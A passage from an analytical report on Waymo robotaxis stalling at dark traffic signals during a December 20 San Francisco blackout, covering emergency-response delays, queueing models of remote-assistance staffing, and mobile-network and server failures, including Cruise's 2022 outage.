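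However, the stationary vehicle ahead may have been another Waymo. If one car waits at a dark signal for a response from remote assistance and four more line up behind it, all five may log a stoppage event, though only the first is at the signal. The caveat is a good reason not to read 1,593 as a count of failed crossings, but dark signals may still have contributed to the other stops.

The two largest figures give a rough upper limit on the share of crossings with a long stop. If every stoppage event had happened at a dark signal, each on a separate crossing, about 23% of the 7,000 crossings would have included a stop of two minutes or more. The true share must be lower. Waymo's claim that its cars coped in the vast majority of cases is consistent with that, if a wait of under two minutes counts as coping. The Taxi Workers Alliance objects that much shorter stalls can cause long backups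 when the lights are out, and the published count excludes them.

The most important missing figure is how long the stops lasted. Each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes, which gives a minimum total of about 53 hours. The total would be about 80 hours if the stops averaged three minutes, and 531 hours if they averaged 20. Waymo has not disclosed the average, the longest stop, the number of requests or how long its staff took to answer them. At the March hearing, its representatives again declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA.

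Reports differ slightly on the number of manual retrievals. If more than 96% of 1,593 events ended with the car driving on, at most 63 did not. SFMTA rounded the remaining 4% up to 64, while SFCTA gave "at least 63". Waymo's counts of 62 cars and two more that first responders moved add up to 64, one more than its percentage allows, so one of those two may not have been logged as a retrieval. The total includes cars that Waymo collected after they had parked out of the way, so fewer than 63 were blocking a lane when a crew came for them.

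### Effects on emergency services

The blackout would have strained the emergency services even without driverless cars. 911 operators answered 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, compared with an average of 507, as crews responded to stuck elevators and building alarms. SFMTA states that the large majority of the 911 calls did not involve driverless cars.

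Between about 3 and 8 PM, dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, which took two hours and 36 minutes in all. One call lasted 53 minutes. Press reports describe it as a 53-minute hold, but SFMTA says the dispatcher was on hold for most of the call. The other 30 calls averaged about three and a half minutes, though some may have been short because a busy dispatcher gave up.

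Fire department dispatch records show three incidents in which Waymo cars got in the way. The earliest involved the car at the substation. The most serious began at 5:14 PM, when dispatchers sent an ambulance to a location near Natoma and 7th streets. A disabled Waymo blocked it on the way. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 PM to have the car moved. At 5:55 PM, about when Waymo suspended its service, they called again to ask when a field team would arrive. SFMTA puts the delay at 40 minutes. It does not report what happened to the patient, or whether the ambulance could have taken another street.

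The third incident was a fire near Grant Avenue in Chinatown. Dispatchers sent crews at 5:32 PM, and the first arrived within four minutes. A later unit found a Waymo fully blocking Grant Avenue at Sacramento Street. The city had already sent driverless car companies two messages asking them to avoid the area. A dispatcher called Waymo at 5:43 PM and was still on hold ten minutes later. The car probably did less harm than if it had blocked the first engine, because one crew had already reached the fire.

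These records are hard to reconcile with Stoddard's statement to the commission in January that the stops in front of emergency vehicles were few and "of short duration". At that point the city had not yet filed its times, and Waymo was still reviewing its logs. In March, however, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response program, told supervisors that the company took full responsibility for the communication gaps. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes him as saying "we did not perform well in that regard".

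The effects on ordinary traffic are less well documented. The city recorded 42 incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved Waymos blocking Muni vehicles, the city's buses and trams, and one Muni vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. A quarter of the reports mentioned several driverless cars at once. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that drivers will go around a single stalled car, but people call 311 when they see several together because it looks dangerous. If he is right, the city's count probably misses many of the cars that stopped alone.

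SFMTA believes its records undercount the problem because staff were too busy to write things down. It found at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car, while Waymo knew of two. The agency acknowledges that it is difficult to separate the effects of stranded cars from those of the outage itself. This difficulty matters much more for general congestion than for the ambulance, since the vehicle in its way is identified in the records.

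The hotline had also failed before. On June 8, 2025, during an earlier activation of the city's emergency operations center, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. Waymo therefore had six months' warning that its hotline could fail in an emergency much smaller than a citywide blackout.

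### Tesla and Zoox cars on the same day

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted the next day that Tesla's robotaxis had been unaffected. The comparison is misleading because Tesla's cars in San Francisco had human drivers. Casey Blaine, representing Tesla, told the commission in January that the company did not operate autonomous vehicles in California. Its cars there used a Level 2 driver-assistance system, which a person in the driver's seat must supervise at all times.

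Tesla (2026) later told the commission that these cars had completed all their rides that day without interruption. That may well be true, but it is weak evidence of how well Tesla's software performed. If the software hesitated at a dark signal, the driver could press the accelerator or take over, and Tesla has not said how often that happened. At most, the result shows that a car with a person in it does not need to wait for a remote answer.

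Tesla used the same filing to argue for keeping remote staff in the United States, where its own remote staff work. Nothing published about December 20 suggests that the location of Waymo's staff caused the delays. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood pressed Waymo on its reliance on workers in the Philippines, and Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied that location "had no implications" that day. Waymo's timeline supports him, since the same offices answered requests promptly until the number of requests jumped.

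Zoox would make a better comparison because it was running a limited, invitation-only service in the city with vehicles that have no driver's seat. But when Mason asked whether the outage had affected its vehicles, Zoox's lawyer said the company needed more time and offered to answer in writing. Zoox did not respond to Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell either. A small fleet could have had trouble without attracting much notice, so the lack of complaints about Zoox is weak evidence that its cars did better.

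### Backlog, bad management or lost mobile coverage

In the first days many experts suspected the mobile network. The outage had knocked out some cellular service, and a car that can't reach its remote helpers will keep waiting for their answer. A Waymo spokesperson gave this theory some support on December 22, telling Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell by email that the scale of the outage and its "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations.

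Waymo then stopped mentioning connectivity. It blamed a backlog of requests in its post of December 23, its filing in January and its testimony in March, as reported. This explanation fits the facts better. The volume of requests could exceed the usual level only if many of them reached Waymo's staff, so most cars evidently had a connection. A network failure would also have been easier for the company to admit than a shortage of its own staff, so Waymo is less likely to have dropped the connectivity explanation to protect itself.

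Lost mobile coverage could have made things worse in some blocks at about the time of the 5 PM surge, because backup batteries at mobile masts can run down a few hours into an outage. Waymo could show whether this happened by publishing when each car sent its request, when the request arrived and when an answer went back.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. He said Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. His view is compatible with Waymo's explanation of why the cars waited, because he faults the company for continuing to send cars into a situation where they would have to wait.

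By its own timeline, Waymo suspended service 55 minutes after the surge, but city records show that a Waymo was already blocking a fire crew more than three and a half hours before the suspension. By 3 PM, Waymo knew that the outage had reached its own buildings. Although a single stuck car is a poor reason to shut down a service on an ordinary day, Waymo could have started clearing the streets then, while there was still daylight and its staff were answering promptly.

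Waymo said it waited because PG&E's estimates of when power would return proved too optimistic, and because company protocol was to take riders to their destinations instead of canceling trips in progress. The second reason has some merit, since parts of the subway and rail network had also shut down and stranded riders would have had few ways home. But Waymo could have stopped accepting new riders at 3 PM and still completed every trip in progress.

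The two sides also disagree about whether Waymo should have anticipated the problem. Waymo calls the outage a "novel challenge" and says its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller ones. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at the federal road safety agency, told Axios that this was not an edge case because "California loses power all the time." Waymo had dealt with dark signals before, but not with so many of them, for so long, with so large a fleet. Koopman and Cummings have the stronger argument, because Waymo knew how many cars it had and how often they asked for help at a dark signal, and could have used those figures to estimate how many requests a citywide outage would produce.

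### The learned software and the cautious rule

Waymo's confirmation procedure probably caused more of the disruption than its trained models did. Waymo says it wrote the procedure "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and Stoddard told the commission that the procedure was biased towards asking for confirmation. The cars also had to wait for a reply, however long it took.

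The course of the afternoon is the best evidence for this. The cars mostly got through the dark signals at 3 PM, but many stood still at 6 PM, though they were presumably running the same software and meeting the same dark signals. The biggest known change between those times was how long an answer took.

The models may still have contributed. Rain and darkness could have made them less certain about the scene, causing the cars to send more requests. Judging how much this mattered requires knowing what share of crossings led to a request. If it was one in ten, the cars sent about 700 requests and handled the other 6,300 or so crossings alone, which would mean the software performed rather well. If it was one in two, they sent about 3,500, and either the models were often uncertain or Waymo had set the threshold for asking far too low. Waymo's statement that cars ask "in some cases" is consistent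 with either share.

Some reports from the day don't fit the account of cars waiting at the line. Fortune described Waymos that stopped in the middle of an intersection, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. The software had already chosen to proceed in those cases. Cross traffic may then have blocked the cars, or the software may have changed its assessment halfway across. The second would be a failure of prediction or planning that quicker answers might not have prevented.

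The Taxi Workers Alliance also cites people who said they saw Waymos drive through dark junctions without stopping. The evidence is thin because the Alliance, which opposes the company, is repeating online comments quoted by a local news site. If this did happen, it would be a more dangerous error than waiting, and clearly a fault in the driving software. Waymo's published figures could not show it, because a car that drives straight through a dark signal logs no stoppage event and might even be counted among the 7,000 successful crossings.

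## Why remote human help runs short when many cars ask at once

Waymo's cars waited at dark traffic signals on December 20 because too many of them needed an answer from the same small group of remote staff. That group keeps up easily on an ordinary day, but it falls behind when every car's requests rise even modestly at the same time.

### One request from start to finish

Waymo's helpers don't watch particular cars, so they learn of a problem only when a car's software reports one. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) points out that this leaves a gap when people around a car urgently need it to move but its software hasn't requested help.

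According to Waymo's reply to Senator Markey, the company's system matches each request with a free agent who is certified for that type of task. Simple tasks include checking whether a cabin is empty or clean, and harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle. A separate Event Response Team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. After answering a request, an agent returns to a common pool and takes the next one, which may come from another city. Tesla's helpers also work from a queue, and internal software assigns each of them a car.

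A remote helper may answer with a yes or no, a fact about the scene or a suggested path. Tesla's helpers can also move the car a short distance forwards or backwards, reboot its systems or change its destination.

Developers say that the car can refuse bad advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a car did not take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up and followed a new suggestion. But *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on a helper's wrong information and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. Refusals also take up helpers' time. If cars turn down one answer in five and then send a new request, each problem takes 1.25 answers on average.

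Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) notes that a car's surroundings can change while it waits for an answer. For example, a delivery van may drive off, and the car no longer needs help. Some developers have a fallback for when no answer comes. Interiano wrote that an Aurora truck would make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. A Motional car stays stopped, and the company may send someone to it.

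A request about a vehicle blocking the road can lapse when the vehicle drives off, but a request about a dark traffic signal stays in the queue until an agent deals with it. This could affect agents' workload as much as the number of requests does. For example, if four in five ordinary requests lapsed before an agent got to them and none lapsed in a blackout, the same number of requests would bring five times as much work.

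### Seventy helpers for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo reported about 70 remote helpers for about 3,000 cars. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) confirms that this figure counts the people on duty, including the Event Response Team, although KQED wrote that the company "currently employs" 70. The total staff must be much larger. Waymo's sample shifts last nine hours, and filling 70 seats around the clock with people who work five such shifts a week takes about 260 people, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

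Not all 70 people can answer a given question, because some lack the certificate for it and others are busy handling collisions.

Waymo declined to give Markey its ratio of helpers to cars, but two other numbers in the same letter imply about one helper for every 43 cars. Remote driving needs far more people per vehicle. Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, simulated Dutch trucks whose remote drivers stay with them for a whole trip. Avoiding all delay took up to 0.6 drivers per truck, and accepting a small delay reduced this to 0.4. Waymo has about 0.02 helpers per car, because its helpers spend seconds on a car instead of hours.

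All seven developers that Markey questioned refused to say how often their cars get help, but Waymo's other figures imply a rough upper limit for its cars. They drove about four million miles a week, or about 400 miles a minute. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 helpers working without a pause could give 140 answers a minute, or about one for every three miles driven. The true rate is probably well below that, since helpers who are never idle can't answer promptly.

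Waymo decides how many remote staff it needs by tracking requests by city and time of day and combining them with forecasts of trips and miles. This is a sensible way to staff an average Saturday evening, but it can't anticipate a surge in requests after a substation fire.

### Why staffing for the average usually works

The load on a group of helpers is the number of requests per minute times the minutes each request takes, divided by the number of helpers. At a load of 1, every helper would have to work without a break to keep up.

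This example assumes 800 cars and 20 helpers who need 30 seconds per request. Waymo says that its cars get an answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, while Koopman speaks of "a few tens of seconds" in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. At the assumed speed, the 20 helpers can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car sends a request after 25 minutes of driving on average, about 32 requests arrive per minute. The load is 32 × 0.5 ÷ 20 = 0.8, so about 16 helpers are busy at any time.

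Requests arrive unevenly, so some cars have to wait even at this load. But when cars run into trouble independently, the number that need help at once usually stays close to its average. The standard deviation is roughly the square root of that average, or about 4 here. By Erlang C, the standard formula for such queues, about one request in four has to wait, and the average wait across all requests is under two seconds.

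An operator can employ fewer helpers per car as its fleet grows and still answer promptly. With 3,200 cars and 80 helpers, 64 cars need help on average, with a standard deviation of 8. The 16 spare helpers cover two standard deviations instead of one.

That saving depends on the cars having problems at different times, but in a blackout many have them at once. If the average in the smaller fleet jumps from 16 to 40, that is a rise of six of the old standard deviations. An operator that studied only ordinary days would conclude that such a jump almost never happens.

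### Half the fleet in the queue

Suppose each of the 800 cars sends a request after every 10 minutes of driving in a blackout. If they all kept driving, they would send 80 requests a minute, twice what the helpers can answer, and the load would be 2. The line grows only until the cars still moving send 40 requests a minute, because the fleet has a limited number of cars and a car waiting for an answer doesn't drive into new problems. In a simple model of a call center, where new callers never run out, the line would grow forever at that load.

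If *D* cars are driving, they send *D* ÷ 10 requests a minute. Helpers clear 40 requests a minute, so the two rates match when *D* = 400, and the other 400 cars are stuck. Each is stuck for 400 ÷ 40 = 10 minutes, including the last 30 seconds, when a helper is dealing with its request.

| Driving time between requests | Load if all cars kept driving | Cars driving | Cars stuck | Time stuck per request |
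|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 0.8 | 784 | 16 | About 30 seconds |
| 15 minutes | 1.3 | 600 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 400 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 4 | 200 | 600 | 15 minutes |

The queue stays fairly short until the driving time between requests falls to about 20 minutes. Below that, each minute less adds 40 stuck cars. The queue also forms quickly. If the driving time between requests suddenly drops from 25 minutes to 10, about 260 cars are stuck after 10 minutes and about 380 after half an hour.

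Much of the political argument has been about another delay, the time a signal takes to travel between car and helper. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey gives average one-way times of 0.1 to 0.3 seconds and warns about the slower ones. These delays may matter when a car needs advice quickly, but they add very little to a ten-minute wait in a queue.

The example also suggests withdrawing cars as a remedy. With only 420 cars on the road, 400 would be driving and 20 would be getting help. The other 380 just stand in the street, so an operator that noticed the surge early could withdraw nearly half its fleet and lose almost no service. In practice it would need some margin, and the withdrawn cars would have to reach a parking place, possibly past more dark traffic signals. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its helpers are and will reduce the number of vehicles available if necessary.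 It can also bring in more helpers or transfer work to another center.

### Staffing for requests that arrive in batches

In *Beyond Safety Drivers* (2020), Daw, Hampshire and Pender worked out how many people a remote center needs when requests arrive in groups. They later published a more general version, *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2025).

In the 2020 model, one car in difficulty creates a batch of tasks. The car reports its situation, and a computer simulates many ways the next moments could go. Different helpers then say what the car should do in each case, so that it has an answer ready for whatever happens. A task waits if all the helpers are busy.

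When the batch size and the number of helpers grow together, the number of unfinished tasks, divided by the batch size, provably behaves like the water level in a reservoir. Each batch raises the level suddenly, and the helpers lower it as they finish tasks. If task times follow an exponential distribution, the level falls at a constant rate while tasks are waiting, since every helper is busy. Once every task has a helper, it falls more and more slowly.

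Daw and colleagues calculate how many helpers are needed to keep the chance of finding every helper busy at 0.1%. They assume that batches arrive independently at a steady average rate, that a task takes one minute on average, and that the helpers can handle more than the average demand.

The preprint's main result is that the number of helpers must grow in exact proportion to the batch size, but more slowly than the number of batches per hour. The preprint applies the model to all peak-hour traffic in large American cities, as if every car were driverless. Los Angeles has 2.1 times as much driving as Minneapolis but needs only 1.8 times as many helpers. Doubling the batch size would double the helpers needed in either city. The comparison between cities is more reliable than the helper counts themselves, which look too low. For Los Angeles, the preprint lists 21.5 helpers for each task in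 a typical batch, while its approximate formula gives about 27.

Helpers run short more often when requests arrive in groups, because demand varies more. In the ordinary-day example, 32 requests a minute keep an average of 16 helpers busy, with a standard deviation of 4. If the same requests came in groups of eight, four times a minute, the average would still be 16. According to a formula in the preprint, the standard deviation would rise to about 8.5, and 20 helpers would often be too few.

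A blackout is mostly worse than these batches. The designers of the simulated-futures system can choose a smaller batch, but nobody controls how many cars are near dark signals. Helpers can finish a batch before the next one comes, while a blackout can keep requests high for hours. The staffing formula also requires capacity to exceed average demand, and 20 helpers receiving 80 requests a minute don't meet that condition. A blackout is milder in one respect, because the model has no fixed fleet and so leaves out the effect that stops the queue at 400 cars. The model probably best describes the first minutes of a blackout, when many cars encounter dark signals at about the same time. The fixed-fleet calculation suits the hours that follow.

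### Stuck cars that cause more requests

In the calculation so far, stuck cars only reduce the number of requests, but on a real street they also cause new ones. A car waiting in a lane makes other drivers swerve or stop, and the next driverless car to reach the jam may need help with it. Daw and colleagues discuss research on such "self-exciting" arrivals, where each arrival makes another more likely, but their staffing figures don't include this effect.

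Cars stuck waiting for help can greatly increase how often other cars ask for it. Take an ordinary day with one request per car every 25 minutes, on which 200 stuck cars would double the rate at which the others send requests and 400 would triple it. If fewer than about 76 cars are stuck, the helpers answer requests faster than they arrive, and the queue shrinks. Above that number, the queue grows until about 520 cars are stuck for 13 minutes each.

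In this version, a short surge can leave a jam that persists after the power is back, because the jam now causes new requests for help. Nobody has published a measurement of this feedback on real streets, so the threshold of 76 is only an illustration. But if there is such a threshold, an operator that steps in when 50 cars are stuck has a much easier job than one that waits until there are 100.

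### Which car to answer first

Days after the San Francisco outage, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a shortage of helpers might not be the whole explanation. Across the industry, he had seen inadequate systems for sorting, queuing and reassigning requests when too many arrive. He wrote that poor sorting could create "spiraling delays" beyond what the shortage alone would cause. He also raised the possibility that the cars had rejected all the helpers' recommendations.

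Smith called this speculation, but the load formula gives it some support. Waymo's cars crossed about 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had needed a request and half the requests had come within one hour, helpers would have received about 58 a minute. At 30 seconds each, those requests would have kept about 29 helpers busy. Waymo had about 70 on duty two months later. Unless it had far fewer in December, something else added to the load. Answers may have taken much longer than 30 seconds, few helpers may have had the right certificate, or cars may have sent several requests at the same junction. Poor sorting of requests is also possible, but Waymo hasn't published enough to tell.

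The simplest rule is to answer requests in the order they arrive, but a car stopped at the curb may then get help before one blocking an ambulance. If all requests take equally long, changing the order doesn't shorten the cars' average wait. It can still greatly reduce traffic delays, because some stuck cars hold up many more people than others.

The order in which helpers answer requests matters even more when driverless cars block each other, as Smith saw in images of the outage. If one Waymo is stuck behind another and a helper approves the rear car's move first, that car still has nowhere to go and may need to send another request later. Two cars can also each be waiting for the space the other occupies. Someone then has to move them in the right sequence, which is difficult if separate helpers each see only one car's request. Smith argues that the problem is treating each car as independent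 instead of as part of a larger system.

Suppose the 380 cars waiting for a helper in the blackout example stood in lines of five at dark traffic signals. The helpers would need nine and a half minutes to answer them one by one. If one approval let a whole line cross the junction, the helpers would have to give only 76 answers, which would take two minutes.

Researchers have studied surges in requests for help less than driving a car remotely over a slow connection. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes using compact messages from the cars to identify which are likely to need an operator and to give the operator a quick explanation of the situation.

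### More helpers or fewer requests

In the blackout example, doubling the helpers to 40 would cut the number of stuck cars from 400 to about 45, with an average wait of about six seconds for a helper. Halving the requests instead, to one per car every 20 minutes, would leave about 30 cars stuck, though each car that did ask for help would wait about 20 seconds. Both changes halve the load on each helper, but halving the requests leaves fewer cars stuck because a car that doesn't need to ask also avoids the 30 seconds it takes to handle a request.

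Extra helpers are hard to find at short notice. Motional's training takes about 60 days, and Waymo's agents need a certificate for each type of request. If on-call staff took half an hour to log in, the queue would already be almost at its full length. Keeping 40 people on duty every day would avoid this, but on ordinary days they would be idle 60% of the time. A pool that serves several cities is a cheaper reserve as long as requests don't surge in those cities at the same time, but a car in Phoenix may have to wait behind hundreds in San Francisco.

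The same staff could help more cars if each person handled several at once. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compared ways of controlling vehicles remotely at road works, found this feasible within limits. Its operators were alert and rested, but helpers may be tired by the third hour of a blackout.

Missy Cummings wants the federal government to ensure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Jain told San Francisco supervisors that Waymo's systems can add helpers to meet demand, and Cooper said the company had improved its staffing for major incidents since December. Cooper couldn't say how many people Waymo had added, KQED reported, so outsiders can't judge whether the reserve is large enough.

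Reducing requests works in every car at once and needs no one on standby. The main objection is that each skipped request removes a human check. But some checks are worth more than others, and in a blackout it makes sense to drop those that a car requests even though its software could confidently proceed. Waymo's new blackout marker should reduce requests about dark signals. Helpers also make mistakes, as in the school bus case, and they probably make more when hundreds of cars are waiting.

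A drop in ordinary requests can make a blackout worse if the operator cuts staff to match. Waymo expects its requests per mile to keep falling and says that staffing will change accordingly. Suppose better software halves the ordinary requests in the example, to one every 50 minutes per car, and the operator cuts its helpers from 20 to 10. The ordinary load is still 0.8, so the cut seems safe on ordinary days. But if a blackout still makes each car send a request every 10 minutes, 600 cars will be stuck for half an hour each, instead of 400 for 10 minutes each. Before cutting staff, an operator should check that its software has improved at handling dark signals, not just everyday problems.

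## What happens when cars lose their mobile network or central servers

A car's request can reach a remote helper only if its modem can connect to a mobile mast, the mast has a working internet connection, and the company's servers are running. These links mostly worked during the San Francisco outage, since the requests arrived and formed a queue. When they fail, cars may stay stopped in the street even though helpers are free. A company can lose contact with its whole fleet this way even when every traffic signal works.

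### What travels over the link

A driverless taxi regularly sends the company its position, speed, battery level and any faults. It also sends requests for help, with pictures or video, and carries calls between passengers and support staff. The company sends back trip assignments, news of closed roads, answers to the requests for help, and orders to park or return to the depot.

A car that loses its connection to the company's servers still has its sensors, driving software, stored map and destination, so it could in principle finish its trip. But it can't receive new ride requests, updates about road closures or remote guidance. The company also can't call the car back, which is a serious problem in a blackout, when it may want to clear the streets.

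Video makes up most of the traffic. Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, give these data rates for remote driving, in megabits per second (Mbps):

| Data | Direction | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, braking and acceleration commands | To the car | 0.3 Mbps |
| One camera | From the car | 8 Mbps |
| Three cameras | From the car | 24 Mbps |
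| One lidar with 64 beams | From the car | 277 Mbps |

A helper who only has to confirm that a car may cross a junction could often do so from a still picture. A 200-kilobyte (1.6-megabit) picture contains as much data as one camera produces in a fifth of a second.

### Upload speed and delay in road tests

Fezeu and colleagues drove about 70 loops around central Minneapolis over six months, sending recorded sensor data through ordinary phones on three carriers. Average upload speeds were 47 Mbps on AT&T, 72 on Verizon and 78 on T-Mobile. Carriers design their networks for people who watch video, so downloads were five to eight times as fast, but a driverless car mostly uploads video.

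Average network speed was enough for video from several cameras, but delay was a bigger problem. The industry target is for each picture to reach a remote driver within 100 milliseconds. People steer fairly well with shorter delays, get worse quickly with longer ones, and can hardly steer at all beyond 500 milliseconds. With uncompressed video from one camera on T-Mobile, 29% of pictures missed the target. The best compression reported for that camera reduced this to 0.5%. With three cameras, 4% to 13% of pictures were late, depending on the streaming software.

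Late pictures also tend to come in clusters. When the car switched masts, the average delay nearly doubled, and some of these handovers held up pictures for several seconds or, occasionally, tens of seconds. In one stretch, the upload speed collapsed and the delay rose from 0.1 to 4 seconds. It stayed high for more than half a minute, during which a remote driver would have had almost no current view of the road.

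A faster network would remove only part of the delay in a remote operator's video. Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, drove a Kia Soul remotely over 5G and measured an average delay of 202 milliseconds from the camera to the operator's screen. A message took only 47 milliseconds to go to the car and back, so the camera, video processing and screen probably caused most of the delay. At 30 mph, the car travels about 2.7 meters before the image reaches the operator's screen.

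The median one-way delay between Waymo's cars and its helpers is about 150 milliseconds. That would also be too long to meet the target for remote driving, but the helpers only give advice.

### A crowded cell, a mast without power and a failed server

A link can fail in at least three places, and the car's software can often tell which one it is.

| Fault | What the car can detect | Cars affected |
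|---|---|---|
| Crowded cell | A strong signal, but messages arrive late or go missing | Those within a few blocks |
| Mast without power | The signal disappears, and the modem looks for another mast | Those in the blacked-out area, with more affected as batteries run down |
| Failed company server | The signal and the internet work, but the server doesn't answer | Possibly the whole fleet within seconds |

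A cell is the area that one mast's antenna serves, and all the devices in it share its capacity. Suppose a cell can carry 78 Mbps of uploads, divided equally. With ten devices sending, each gets 7.8 Mbps, just short of the 8 Mbps that video from one camera needs. With 100 devices, each gets 0.78 Mbps, which is too little for video but enough to send a still picture in about two seconds. Real networks don't share capacity equally, and a car at the edge of the cell would get less. Driverless cars can also overload a cell themselves. Ten cars stopped on the same street, each sending video from three cameras, would need 240 Mbps, about three times what the cell can carry.

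Even a small shortage of capacity can make video useless if the software keeps sending every picture. If a camera produces 8 Mbps and the link carries 6 Mbps, then after 30 seconds 60 megabits are waiting in the car. The newest picture will arrive ten seconds late, so a helper would be judging a junction as it looked ten seconds earlier. The software can avoid this by lowering the picture quality or skipping frames as soon as it detects the backlog. In the Minneapolis tests, streaming software that adapts to the network had much shorter delays than software that doesn't, though it still reacted slowly when the radio conditions changed.

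When the power fails, a cell site runs on batteries, which usually last a few hours, or on a generator if it has one. In 2007 the Federal Communications Commission tried to require eight hours of backup at American cell sites, but the rule never took effect. California has required 72 hours since 2020, but only in districts with a high fire risk, which cover little of San Francisco. In October 2019, when PG&E cut power to prevent wildfires, more than half the cell sites in Marin County, just north of San Francisco, went out of service.

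When a mast stops working, nearby phones and cars switch to neighboring masts, which become more crowded. Cars' connections may therefore get worse in steps as more masts fail during an evening blackout, while many cars are already waiting for answers.

A failed server affects cars wherever they are, even where the mobile network is working. A car can detect the failure by sending the server a short message, called a heartbeat, every second or so and waiting for a reply. If several replies in a row are missing, the software can try another internet address. A reply from that address means that the mobile network is working and the fault is probably in the company's systems.

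The software also needs a limit on how long it waits before treating the link as lost. Five seconds would be too short, since ordinary handovers in Minneapolis sometimes caused longer delays, but waiting several minutes would leave a passenger in trouble without support. Developers don't publish the limits they use.

### Whether a lost link should stop the car

Developers differ on what a car should do next. In the replies to Senator Markey that accompany Interiano's, Motional wrote that a car that loses its connection while a helper is assisting it moves to a safe position or stays in one and comes to a controlled stop, partly "to maintain situational awareness of fleet operations". Nuro has several backup connections, but its cars also come to a safe state if all of them fail. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that later closed its taxi service, said its cars could drive without help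 from remote staff but would try to pull off the road if the network had problems, according to KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023).

Whether cars stop when they lose the link or keep driving until they need help matters most when a server fails. In the example fleet of 800 cars, each car requests help after 25 minutes of driving on average. If the server is down for 20 minutes and cars stop as soon as they lose the link, all 800 stop within seconds. If they keep driving until they need an answer, about 440 will have stopped by the end of the outage, assuming none starts moving again on its own. If nine in ten requests are confirmations that the software could do without, and cars skip those while the link is down, only about 60 will have stopped. Making cars less dependent on confirmation requests therefore also protects them against server failures.

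Rather than stop right away, a car that loses its link would do better to finish its trip, accept no new passengers and then drive to a parking place stored in its map. Only a car that can't continue safely on its own would need to stop earlier. There are good reasons for stopping, since without a link a passenger who falls ill can't reach support, police can't get the company to move the car, and nobody at the company can see what it is doing. But these problems are unlikely to arise in any one car during a few minutes, while hundreds of cars stopping together will certainly cause trouble.

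Regulators could learn how fleets respond to lost connections by asking operators how many cars stopped during two recent outages, at Amazon Web Services on October 20, 2025 and at the carrier Verizon on January 14, 2026. Neither outage turned off traffic signals, so the effect of a lost connection would be easier to separate from the other effects of a blackout.

### Several carriers, priority service and satellites

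A second network helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026) drove a car around Modena, Italy, and sent each piece of its video over ordinary 5G and through short-range radio units beside the road at the same time. Where there were roadside units, the copy sent through them arrived first 97% of the time, and 5G filled the gaps between them. The 5G network in Modena had few users, so the tests provide little evidence about crowded cells. A blackout could also turn off the roadside units along with the traffic signals.

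Many companies could get a similar benefit more cheaply by putting SIM cards from two carriers in each car. If each carrier is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are unavailable only 0.01% of the time. In a blackout their failures aren't independent, because carriers often put antennas on the same roof or tower, and separate masts can lose power together. If each carrier has lost half its masts in a district, a car with both may have no signal in a quarter of the district, or as much as half, depending on how much the losses overlap. Fezeu and colleagues conclude that measures in the car, such as dropping frames or using several carriers, can shorten the worst delays but can't fix the network's underlying limits.

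Priority service helps when a cell is crowded, but not when its mast has no power. AT&T's FirstNet, for example, puts emergency workers' devices ahead of other customers'. A taxi company could pay a carrier for some form of priority, which would be enough to get its short requests through. In a disaster, though, the city might object to taxis taking capacity from residents trying to call home.

Satellites can cover an area where every mast has failed, but tunnels and tall buildings block their signals, so coverage would be patchy downtown. Some satellite services can now exchange text messages with ordinary phones. Such a connection is too slow for video, but a car could use it to send a short description of its problem and receive a yes or no, or an order to park.

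These links all lead to the company's server, so none of them helps if that server fails. The company needs a second set of servers in another place, preferably not running the same new software, since a faulty update could otherwise disable both sets at once. It also needs to check that its tools for recovering stuck cars still work when the main servers don't. Cruise apparently lacked that protection in 2022.

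### Cruise's lost servers in 2022

In early 2022, Cruise began offering driverless rides at night to selected members of the public in San Francisco. Wired's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022) gives the fullest account of two failures that followed, drawing on internal company messages and documents.

On the evening of May 18, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes while the cars sat stopped in the street. Staff couldn't see where the cars were, talk to the riders, or guide the cars to the side of the road. A Cruise spokesperson later said the cars had been able to move over by themselves using fallback systems. The documents Wired saw don't show how many did so or how soon.

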